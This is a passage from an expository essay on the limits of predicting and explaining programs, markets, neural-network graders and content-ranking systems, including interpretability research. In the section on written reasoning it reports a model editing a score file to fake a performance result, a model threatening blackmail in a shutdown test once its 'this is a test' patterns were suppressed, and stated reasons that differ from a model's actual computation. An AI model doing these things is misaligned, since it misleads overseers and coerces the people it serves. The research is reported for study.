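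These are worst-case results, and they don't show that any actual group of banks is hard to clear. Still, they are relevant to regulators, whose stress tests cover more than 100 banks and may require solving the clearing problem thousands of times. They also show that people can sometimes make a network more predictable by restricting its contracts, though this rules out some trades that people want to make. Most swaps seem to have been naked in the years around the 2008 financial crisis, and one American insurance regulator put the share at 80 per cent.

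### Bundles that a seller can rig

Schuldenzucker and colleagues assume that nobody has arranged the network to deceive anyone. A seller who can choose the links may be able to exploit the limits on what buyers can compute.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) first describes a deliberately silly contract. It contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percent, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two large primes knows roughly what the contract is worth. Buyers can read the whole contract but can't tell what it is worth, because they can't factor the number.

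Their main result uses more ordinary products. A seller has many classes of loans, such as mortgages from a certain region. Good loans have an even chance of being repaid. A few classes are "lemons", whose borrowers never repay, and only the seller knows which. The seller divides the loans into pools and sells one product for each pool. Each product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

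For example, suppose a product backed by a pool of 100 loans pays nothing if more than 65 default. If all 100 loans are good, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,100. If the seller replaces 30 of them with lemons, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. Lemons scattered at random among many pools would do little harm, because few pools would get enough of them to cross the threshold. A seller can therefore profit by concentrating the lemons in some pools and charging the usual price for every product.

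Buyers can see which loans are in which pool, so they could look for a group of pools that share suspiciously many loans from the same classes. With unlimited computing power, they could try every group of classes and catch the seller. But there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 classes out of 1,000, and Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method can tell a rigged portfolio from a random one. Nobody has proved this assumption, though it was consistent with the best methods known in 2012. A better method would weaken the result.

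If the assumption holds, pooling can leave buyers worse off than if they had bought the loans directly, although honest pooling would have protected them from most of the effect of the lemons. The damage is smaller, but still present, with more common products, whose payments fall gradually as defaults increase. Publishing all the contracts wouldn't help, since the model already assumes that every transaction is public. In some versions, buyers can't prove that the seller cheated even after they have lost their money.

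It is unclear how much of this happened in practice. Arora and colleagues admit that their theory would be hard to test, partly because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades. They also describe products that a seller can't rig this way in their simple setting, so here too the choice of contract affects what buyers can find out.

### Programs that respond to each other

The models above settle each contract once, but AI systems that trade or negotiate may respond to each other many times. Wolfram studied repeated interaction in the June 2026 essay *Games between Programs*, using programs small enough to test in every possible pairing.

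In Wolfram's main game, two programs each choose black or white in every round. One scores a point if the colours match and loses one if they don't, and the other scores the opposite. Each program is a finite-state machine. Its current state determines its choice, and its opponent's choice determines its next state. He played all 22 different machines with two states against each other, then did the same for all 956 with three states.

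He found no simple rule for which machines win. Among the three-state machines, success had no strong connection with how complicated a machine's behaviour was. When he scored these machines by the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, the top machines took more than 500 rounds to settle into their final order. "Tit for tat", a strategy of copying the opponent's last move that had won a famous tournament of programs submitted by people, ranked well down the list of two-state machines.

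Wolfram concludes that there is basically no choice but to run such competitions and see what happens. For his smallest machines, that doesn't take long. A game between two three-state machines starts to repeat after at most 8 rounds, and the repeating part is at most 9 rounds long, so someone who has watched 17 rounds can predict the rest of the game. But the limit grows quickly with the number of machines and states. Twenty machines with ten states each, all reacting to each other, could take up to 10²⁰ rounds to repeat, one for each possible combination of their states.

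Programs that use the whole history of the game needn't repeat their moves. Wolfram also used cellular automata that take all of the opponent's past moves as their starting row. Two of them, numbered 6 and 7, behave simply on their own. Against each other they produced a complicated sequence with no visible repetition, and after 500 rounds it was still unclear which would win. The complexity came from linking the two programs, though 500 rounds are not proof that there is no shortcut for predicting the game.

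Wolfram also used random mutation to develop a ten-state machine that beat all 22 two-state machines. It won by settling into different groups of states against different opponents. This partly explains its success, but he says there is no obvious way to describe how strategies that arise this way work.

The study provides little evidence of how often such surprises would occur among real contracts. It covers only games between two very small programs and, like Wolfram's lists of Turing machines, gives equal weight to every possible program, including ones nobody would choose. Some of the most successful cellular automata also behaved very simply and forced their opponents to do the same.

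### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets already contain many programs that respond to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices recovered within the hour.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is the official account of that day's flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading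 volume, without regard to price or time.

This rule is easy to understand, but its effect depended on what other traders did with the contracts. High trading volume can mean many willing buyers, or it can mean traders are passing the same contracts among themselves. If each contract changes hands a dozen times within a minute, a 9 per cent rule calls for selling slightly more than one new contract for each one already sold. CNNMoney reported that the program responded to rising volume that day by placing more sell orders.

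In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The trouble also spread to individual shares, partly because traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. The safeguard followed a rule to pause trading when waiting orders were about to push the price too far, so it could work without anyone explaining the crash.

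The crash lasted about half an hour, but investigators took almost five months to explain it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. In the E-mini market, all trading took place on one exchange and investigators could see which account had made each trade, so missing records there don't explain the delay.

The cause of the crash remained in dispute after the final report. Nanex, a company that sells market data, claimed that the mutual fund's program had never placed orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were of that kind. In a separate article also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different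 markets together, though they call their evidence suggestive. The US government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader who placed orders he meant to cancel, had helped cause the crash, but that claim is also disputed.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together, these firms and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund wanted to sell. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". A crash of this kind can happen without any program malfunctioning, so checking each program separately might well have found nothing wrong.

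### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A more recent cascade involved contracts closer to those Wolfram has in mind. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let them bet on a price with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent. To avoid further losses, the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position before or around that point. These forced sales can push the price down and trigger more liquidations.

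If liquidation doesn't cover the losses, some exchanges take the rest from traders who were winning. This practice, called autodeleveraging, is a last resort that follows a public rule (*Autodeleveraging*, 2025). Traders can know the rule in advance but not whether it will apply to them, because that depends on everyone else's positions at the time. If it does, someone whose winning bet offset a loss elsewhere would suddenly lose that protection.

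On 10 October 2025, an announcement of new US tariffs on Chinese goods set off a crash. Exchanges liquidated positions worth more than $19 billion within 24 hours, according to the consultancy FTI Consulting, which *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) cites. On one exchange, Hyperliquid, autodeleveraging closed all or part of many accounts within five minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts that day's autodeleveraging total at about $2.05 billion, counting only the 75 coins it covers.

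The sequence of forced sales is harder to establish, and there seems to be no official investigation like the one of 2010. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Binance, another large exchange, no longer provides its records of individual liquidations, so the paper has to infer them from other figures, such as the total value of open positions. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) uses a more detailed trading log, but the log begins only in May 2025, so the paper can examine only one of seven major cascades, the one in October, in that detail.

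Knowing what triggered a cascade isn't enough to tell whether a warning pattern preceded it, either. The same study compares price movements before seven cascades and finds a warning pattern before five of them. The two without it, in February and October 2025, followed tariff news, but so did one of the five, in April 2025.

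## Can a neural network's decision inside a contract be explained?

Unlike the programs in these market cascades, which followed written rules, the neural network in contract A grades fruit by rules that nobody wrote. For such cases, Wolfram proposed a clause of the form "if the machine learning system says X then do Y".

The clause and the consequences of each grade are easy to read. But the text doesn't show why a particular shipment gets one grade rather than the other, and $40,000 depends on the grade.

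### From a photograph to a grade

A neural network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers recording each pixel's colour. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's totals, until a final unit produces a score. If the score is high enough, the grade is "Fancy".

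During training, a program compares the network's grades with an expert's on thousands of photographs and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the errors. The units gradually start responding to certain patterns in the pictures, which researchers call *features*.

A simple example shows why a feature can be hard to name. Suppose a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, the brownness *b* of the apples and their shine *s*. Its only unit computes *u* = 2*b* − *s*, or zero if that is negative. The score is 0.5 − 3*u*, and a positive score means "Fancy". Apples with *b* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4 give *u* = 0.2 and a score of −0.1, so they fail. If a brighter lamp raises the shine to 0.5, the same apples score 0.2 and pass.

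The brown marks and the dim light both contributed to the low grade, through a quantity that has no English name. We can still describe it as "twice the brownness minus the shine", because the network is small and its inputs have names. A real network starts from pixels, and its later units combine thousands of earlier ones that may have no names either.

### Why Wolfram expects no explanation

In 2019, a US Senate subcommittee asked Wolfram to testify about how internet companies select content and whether Congress should consider requiring them to explain their algorithms. Wolfram replied in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* that for "a well-optimized computation, there's not likely to be a human-understandable narrative" of how it works inside.

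He argues that training favours whatever features make the task easiest, whether or not people have a concept for them. Occasionally a feature might match a word such as "pointedness", but he expects most won't. He thinks computational irreducibility makes it "basically inevitable" that finite human language and knowledge will be inadequate for describing such a computation. He compares the problem to tracing every neuron in someone's brain, which might let us predict what the person will do but not explain why in psychological terms.

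One of Wolfram's own examples shows that some decisions have simple explanations. Suppose the pictures used to train a network include spotted dogs but no spotted cats. The network may then label a spotted cat as a dog because of its spots. This explanation uses ordinary words, and an engineer could test it by painting out the spots and running the network again. Wolfram argues that we can't expect explanations like this in general.

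He considered the thesis uncontroversial, but it doesn't follow from irreducibility alone, which is about predicting results. The grower wants to know the reason for a grade after the network has run. An irreducible system can still have features that people can describe, as the summaries of rule 146 and other cellular automata showed. It also isn't clear that trained networks are so well optimised that nothing in them matches a human concept, since they learn from labels that people chose and from pictures of things that people have words for. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many of their features have names.

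### Two attempts at a proof

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system and its explanation as two functions, *f* and *g*, that take the same inputs and give the same kind of output. The explanation is a simpler stand-in for the system. Rao measures the complexity of *g* by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(*g*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The "Complexity Gap Theorem" says that if

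K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*,

then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. The constant *c* depends only on the type of computer that runs the programs.

To prove this, suppose that *g* matched *f* on every input. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it adds little to the definitions. It guarantees that a simple rule will disagree with the network on at least one input, but doesn't identify which. Even a small grey photograph, 100 pixels square with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, nearly all of which look like noise. A simple rule could disagree with the network about some of the noise and still agree with it about every photograph of fruit anyone will ever take.

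Rao makes the stronger claim that if a function is random, meaning its answer to each input is an independent coin toss, any explanation appreciably shorter than the function will usually be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be right as stated, because a program could store the correct answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and answer "no" to the rest. It would be about 60 per cent as long as the function and wrong on only about 20 per cent of the inputs. Rao's counting argument works for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the function. But a network that grades fruit well is far from random, because similar apples usually get similar grades.

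Kolmogorov complexity also measures something different from what concerns Wolfram. In Rao's terms, rule 30 has a perfect and very simple explanation, the rule itself, but knowing the rule doesn't let anyone foresee the pattern. Even a network with millions of weights might compute something quite simple, but no general method can determine whether it does, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

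An explanation that fails on some inputs can still be useful. Suppose the rule "not Fancy if more than 5 per cent of the surface is brown" matches the network's grade for 980 of the last 1,000 shipments. A grower could use it to decide which apples to send. The rule is less helpful in a dispute over one shipment, because even if it matches the network's grade, the network may have responded to something else, such as a dark photograph. A cheat would also look for cases like the 20 where the rule and the network disagree. Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and a low average error is enough for planning but does not protect against cheats.

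Rao also argues that a much simpler explanation can describe a system's behaviour near one particular input. The argument clearly shows only that if the network's score changes slowly, very similar photographs will get nearly the same score. That explanation is accurate and short, but it doesn't tell the grower why the score was low. For a wider range of photographs, Rao's proof assumes that a short program can return the right score for each part of the range without storing those scores, and it doesn't justify this assumption.

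Cheng (2026) makes a different argument about the large language models behind chatbots in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If human-readable rules could fully explain such a model, describing its behaviour on every input, they would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so the rules can't describe everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones such rules can't capture.

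This history shows only that the rules people managed to write were weak. Researchers might extract better rules from a network that already works. If "human-readable" means short enough for one person to read and understand, Cheng may well be right that no complete set of such rules exists, but then the same is probably true of many large programs that people wrote.

The word "precisely" in Cheng's title is also too strong. The rules may leave out a model's mistakes as well as its abilities. For example, one of Wolfram's Turing machines seemed to add one but turned 7 into 9, a fault that the rule "add one" didn't describe.

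Cheng also denies that a model could explain itself, citing Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal system is incomplete. But that theorem limits what such a system can prove, and programmers have long written programs that print their own full source code. Cheng does accept that research into networks can reduce dangerous blind spots and give people a "local causal understanding" of some of what a model does. That kind of understanding is enough for a grower with one disputed shipment.

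### Tracing one answer through the network

Interpretability researchers study how a network produces its outputs, partly by looking for features that people can name. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) describes two papers from the AI company Anthropic that trace the steps from a particular prompt to the response of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features with arrows that show how strongly each one influenced others.

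A single unit in a neural network often takes part in many unrelated features. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the first using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version in which each feature is computed from the model's activity at one layer and helps reproduce the output of that layer and every later one.

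For a particular prompt, the researchers put the transcoder's features in place of the parts it imitates. The imitation is imperfect, so they add "error nodes" that supply whatever it missed. They also freeze the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on the others. The influence of one feature on another then reduces to multiplication and addition. In a simplified version of the formula in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), it is

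*a* = Σₛ *f*ₛ *J*ₛ *g*.

Here *f*ₛ is what the earlier feature adds to the output of layer *s*, *J*ₛ describes how a change there carries through to the later feature, and *g* is the pattern the later feature responds to. The sum over the layers gives the strength of the arrow. Researchers then remove weak arrows, group similar features and label them.

An attribution graph for the fruit network might lead from a "brown patch" feature through a "bruise" feature to a lower score. Nobody seems to have made one for a contract, but *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a model that generates images. Each of its graphs explains one feature, such as "cat eyes", at one place and one stage of producing the image, so explaining a whole image would take many graphs.

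Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which suggests that some of its features correspond to concepts rather than particular words. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they presented were successes. If that share held for fruit grading, which nobody has tested, two or three of our ten growers would get an answer.

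Even a graph that seems to explain a decision can be wrong. Its error nodes, which people can't interpret, ensure that the substitute model gives the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the named features produced the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in one kind of graph, removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model, so the part people can interpret depends on them.

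The transcoder may also take a different route to the same result. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post by Georg Lange and colleagues arguing that training encourages transcoders with features spanning several layers to learn unfaithful circuits. Because one feature can contribute to many later layers, the transcoder can go straight from an early clue to the final result and skip a step that the original model takes.

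Labelling the features takes a lot of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for this and gets useful labels, though it tests only one model, on a limited set of tasks that includes 15 existing graphs. Its method ignores where the features are in the network and how they influence one another. A wrong label can turn a correct graph into a false explanation, so someone still has to change the labelled feature and see whether the output changes as expected.

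### Words the model hasn't written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the "Jacobian lens", a method for finding words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity affects the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. If *h* is the activity and *J* the average effect, *Jh* estimates what the activity contributes to the final layer. The model's last step then turns this estimate into a score for every item in its vocabulary. The few highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activity.

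Averaging over many prompts shows what an activity pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, apart from how the model uses the pattern in one prompt. The words the lens shows can also refer to steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the network, although the answer was only "8". When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

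The researchers thus applied the one-change test from the fruit example inside the network. This gives a short explanation in ordinary words, supported by experimental evidence, which is more than Wolfram expected in 2016.

However, the lens covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic says that the patterns the lens detects, which the researchers call the "J-space", hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

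Removing the entire J-space reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Grading a photograph for the fruit contract is also a kind of quick classification, so it may not leave much for a lens like this to read. The method seems better suited to a language model that has to work through several facts to decide whether a supplier made "reasonable efforts".

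The basic lens also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, so it can't show how many features have no name. The other nine tenths of the activity may be as foreign to human language as Wolfram suspects, or other methods may be able to describe much of it.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language models in this way, replicated the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he predicts that the lens will produce many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important. He would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses. In a dispute over fruit, the word "bruise" in the readout would be a reason to investigate further,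 but showing that the bruise affected the grade would take a test like the spider swap.

### Choosing a model that people can read

The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by using a simpler model. Rao points out that if a function is simple enough for people to understand, it is its own perfect explanation. For example, a contract could give a shipment two penalty points if more than 5 per cent of the surface is brown, one if any apple is too small and one if the colour is uneven. Two or more points would mean "not Fancy". The grower could recalculate the grade by hand and see exactly what would have changed it.

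Some program would still have to measure these things from a photograph. Counting brown pixels is easy, but telling a bruise from the shadow of a leaf might take another neural network. That network would have a narrower task, though, and the grower and the buyer could check the photograph for a bruise themselves, without having to agree on everything that makes fruit "Fancy".

According to Cheng, Wolfram objects to simpler models because requiring machine learning to be understandable would deprive it of the power of irreducible computation. The history of expert systems supports Wolfram for tasks as open-ended as using language. But Cheng acknowledges that expert systems succeeded in some narrow domains, and fruit grading could be such a domain.

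The parties can test whether the points system does as well as the network by giving both the same thousand shipments and comparing their results with the verdicts of expert inspectors. If it does, there is no reason to accept the network's opacity. If it gets two more shipments in every hundred wrong than the network does, and each mistake costs $40,000, the extra errors average $800 a shipment. The parties can then decide whether a readable rule is worth that much to them.

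A readable rule may also be easier to game. A grower could remove brown apples until the shipment is just under 5 per cent brown and leave every other defect alone. But a network can be gamed too. Wolfram noted in 2016 that if a network's answers are repeatable, a cheat can use machine learning to look for cases where it fails.

### Does a model's written reasoning explain its decision?

If the grader is a language model that can read images, the contract could require it to give reasons. It might write that a third of the apples have brown marks and that the shipment is therefore "not Fancy". This would look like the explanation the grower wanted, but the model could have produced the grade in some other way.

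Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who wrote the first part of the *External commentary*, cite a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model adds numbers. The study found that the model's account of its method had little to do with how it had reached the answer. People also invent explanations for their own choices, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, and many cases are well documented. So the reasons a human fruit inspector gives aren't fully reliable either.

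A model's text can also leave out what the model is computing. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the output contained only the sentence. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of improving the system. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

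In another case, something the model hadn't written seems to have affected its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone reading only the model's output could easily have missed that its good behaviour might depend on treating the situation as a test.

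However, a model's reports are sometimes closely connected to its internal activity. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". They also trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks. Removing the patterns this training had added largely reversed the improvement.

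These experiments show that written reasons can be accurate or misleading, but they don't measure how often each happens. Reasons that a model writes before its decision may deserve more trust than those it writes afterwards, because the model uses its own earlier text as input. According to Anthropic, writing out intermediate steps lets Claude do more processing than a single pass through the network allows. If a decision takes more steps than the model can do internally, the model has to do some of the work in the text.

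The grower can test a written reason by having someone change "a third of the apples have brown marks" to "none of the apples has brown marks" and then letting the model continue to a grade. If the grade changes to "Fancy", the sentence mattered. If the grade stays the same, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or the model may have detected the brown marks again in the photograph. Repeating the test with the marks also edited out of the photograph would help to show which explanation is right.

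## What have people learned from opening up content ranking?

Content ranking is the automated choice and ordering of posts, videos, search results or advertisements for each user. It raises the same difficulty as the fruit grader, on a much larger scale. A neural network trained on examples helps to score each post, and the score affects who sees it. Since 2023, X (formerly Twitter) has published parts of its ranking code, which has given outsiders unusual access to one such system. Other researchers have studied the same feed through experiments that don't rely on the code.

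### How a feed chooses its posts

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses code that X released in 2025 to trace the stages that produce its main feed, "For You". The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't follow. It attaches information to each candidate, predicts how the user would react, and combines the predictions into a score. Filters before and after scoring remove posts, such as those that are too old or that the user has already seen. Finally, the system mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements.

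Much of the information is in the form of features, which here are lists of numbers. In the version that X (2026) describes, one neural network turns the user's history into a list, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. To find suitable posts by strangers, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. With two numbers per list, a user at (2, −1) and a post at (3, 1) would get 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. A higher total means a better match. Even the small demonstration model that X provides uses 256 numbers per list.

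A further network estimates the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, report it and so on. X's formula for the score is

score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ P(action *i*),

where the weight *w* determines how much each action counts. Blocking and reporting have negative weights.

Suppose that a like has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −100, and that the company is choosing between 10 and 5 for a reply. Posts by strangers have their scores multiplied by 0.75, the default in X's 2025 code. The other numbers are invented:

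| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe from a followed account | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| News story from a followed account | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Insult from a stranger | 5% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The insult ranks above the recipe if a reply counts as much as ten likes, but below it if a reply counts as much as five. The network's predictions are the same in both cases, so anyone who knows how much replies and likes count can explain the change without understanding the network. It is much harder to explain why the network predicted a 6 per cent chance of a reply to the insult.

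### Wolfram's case against looking inside

Wolfram wrote in his Senate testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), that he didn't think anyone could usefully audit these systems by examining their inner workings. He argued partly that well-optimised networks in general have no explanation people could follow, but he also considered what an auditor might look for.

An auditor with a precise definition of bias could search the training data for it, but Wolfram thought this would usually reveal no more than studying the system's behaviour. He granted that the source code might contain an explicit "if" statement that revealed what somebody intended. But most of the system would consist of trained networks, in which he thought nobody could tell deliberate features from accidental ones. Even with the complete program, an auditor generally could not prove that it would never show a user some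 particular kind of bad content.

Senator John Thune, who chaired the hearing, was preparing a bill that would let people use a platform without having its content ranked using their data. Wolfram objected that a system with no information about its users could only recommend whatever was most popular. He didn't think withholding only some facts would help either, because a system with enough other data can deduce them, which he calls "data deducibility".

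For example, suppose half of all users support party A and half support party B, and the system has no record of who supports which. If a user follows an account that is twice as popular with A's supporters as with B's, the odds that the user supports A are 2 to 1. Five such clues, if they are independent, raise the odds to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. A network can learn to combine clues like this without anyone intending it to.

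*Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, includes examples from two other witnesses. Tristan Harris, who ran the Center for Humane Technology, said computers could identify people's political affiliation from the text of their tweets with about 80 per cent accuracy. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute at New York University described a hiring tool Amazon had abandoned. It had learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

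These examples don't fully support Wolfram's claim that a system can work out almost any attribute of a person, since 80 per cent accuracy still puts one person in five in the wrong group. But they do show why deleting a fact from the data may not stop a system from using it.

### Disagreement at the hearing

Thune asked Richardson to respond to Wolfram on transparency. She called transparency an interim step that was almost necessary for judging a technology's benefits and risks, because it lets legislators see what choices a company has made and decide whether the company should be liable for them. She added that ranking systems were black boxes legally as well as technically, because companies were using trade secrecy to resist inspection. She saw no evidence that legitimate inspection would hurt them competitively, and she wanted Congress to make them waive trade secrecy claims.

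She and Wolfram were partly talking about different things. He meant explaining why a network ranked one post above another. She was more concerned with the goals and design decisions of people at the company, such as how many likes a reply is worth. A company can disclose those even if nobody can explain the network.

Senator Jacky Rosen, a former software developer, asked about something like nutrition labels. Wolfram replied that those labels depend on 150-year-old chemistry, whereas nobody can quickly summarize what a computation will do. He seems right about the contents of a feed, but the weights in the scoring formula would fit on a label.

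In another exchange, the witnesses could not settle from anecdotes whether platforms were politically biased. Senator Ron Johnson read out a long list of accounts that Instagram had suggested to his conservative staff after they followed the news site Politico. Nearly all of them seemed liberal to him, and he suspected political bias. Wolfram guessed that Instagram had suggested the accounts because they were popular with its users, and Richardson thought that some of them had been in the news. Senator Jon Tester had the opposite impression, that platforms were steering people towards conservative content.

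### What readers found in X's code

When X first published its code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. Some of the ranking rules could be read directly from the code. For example, X sells a blue checkmark as part of a subscription, and the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by people who had one, by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who didn't. In the example above, multiplying by 4 would raise the cake recipe's score from 0.30 to 1.20, far above the insult's.

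Wolfram had conceded that an explicit instruction like this might reveal an intention. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a blog post by S. Messing, who found a set of weights in a document accompanying the code. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then reacted to the reply. Messing warned that the weights still weren't enough to explain the ranking, because X had left out the trained model and its data.

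In September 2025 X added about 65,000 lines of code in a single update, bringing the total to about 615,000. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed to the programs and data behind it. They found 13 places where code that the feed depends on relied on something X hadn't published. The ranking networks and the real weights were missing. The release sets all 30 weights to zero by default, which would give every post a score of zero, and X sets the actual values elsewhere.

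In the 2025 code, the boosts for paying users were gone or no longer ran. But the ranking network now receives the author's checkmark status as an input, which might raise a post's score, lower it or do neither. A reader of the 2023 code could see the size of a boost (4), but the 2025 code doesn't show whether paying helps. If data deducibility applies here, removing the input might not settle that, because the network might recognise many paying accounts by other traits.

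The 2025 code can also remove posts that Grok, X's own language model, has labeled as spam, gore, adult content or violence, though these filters are off by default. X didn't publish Grok's instructions or any definition of "spam". Much like with the sale contract and its fruit-grading network, anyone can read the rule that removes posts labeled as spam, but can't see why a post gets that label.

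A large release is also easy to misread. X's code still included three old pipelines that the 2025 feed no longer uses. They refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported mechanisms X no longer runs if they hadn't checked which parts of the code were still connected. Even after checking, they couldn't tell which parts X runs, or with what settings.

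Still, Bekavac and Mayer could use the code to check one sensitive claim. Grok can label posts as politically left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations. They found no filter, multiplier or network input in the release that used the label. This narrows down where the label could have an effect, though it could still have one through X's unpublished systems.

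In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A network based on Grok now predicts a user's reactions from their past likes, replies and shares. X's own description shows that the system still has some hand-written rules, which lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjust the scores of posts by strangers, and filter out muted words and blocked accounts. People can read these rules, but the network determines what is likely to interest someone.

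According to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a page from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the January release had no training data and apparently no weights for the scoring formula. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, argues that X no longer needs to write a political preference into its code. A network trained on reactions can learn that anger attracts them, and he thinks this favours populist and right-wing accounts. This is plausible, but he is reasoning from what such training tends to produce and doesn't report any measurements of X's network.

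Musk had promised monthly releases with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. An update on 15 May 2026 added a small trained model that anyone can run. A researcher could remove one like from a user's history, run the model again and see how its predictions change. But X calls this a "mini" model, and it has only two main processing layers, so the results may not hold for the model behind the real feed.

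### What experiments found without the code

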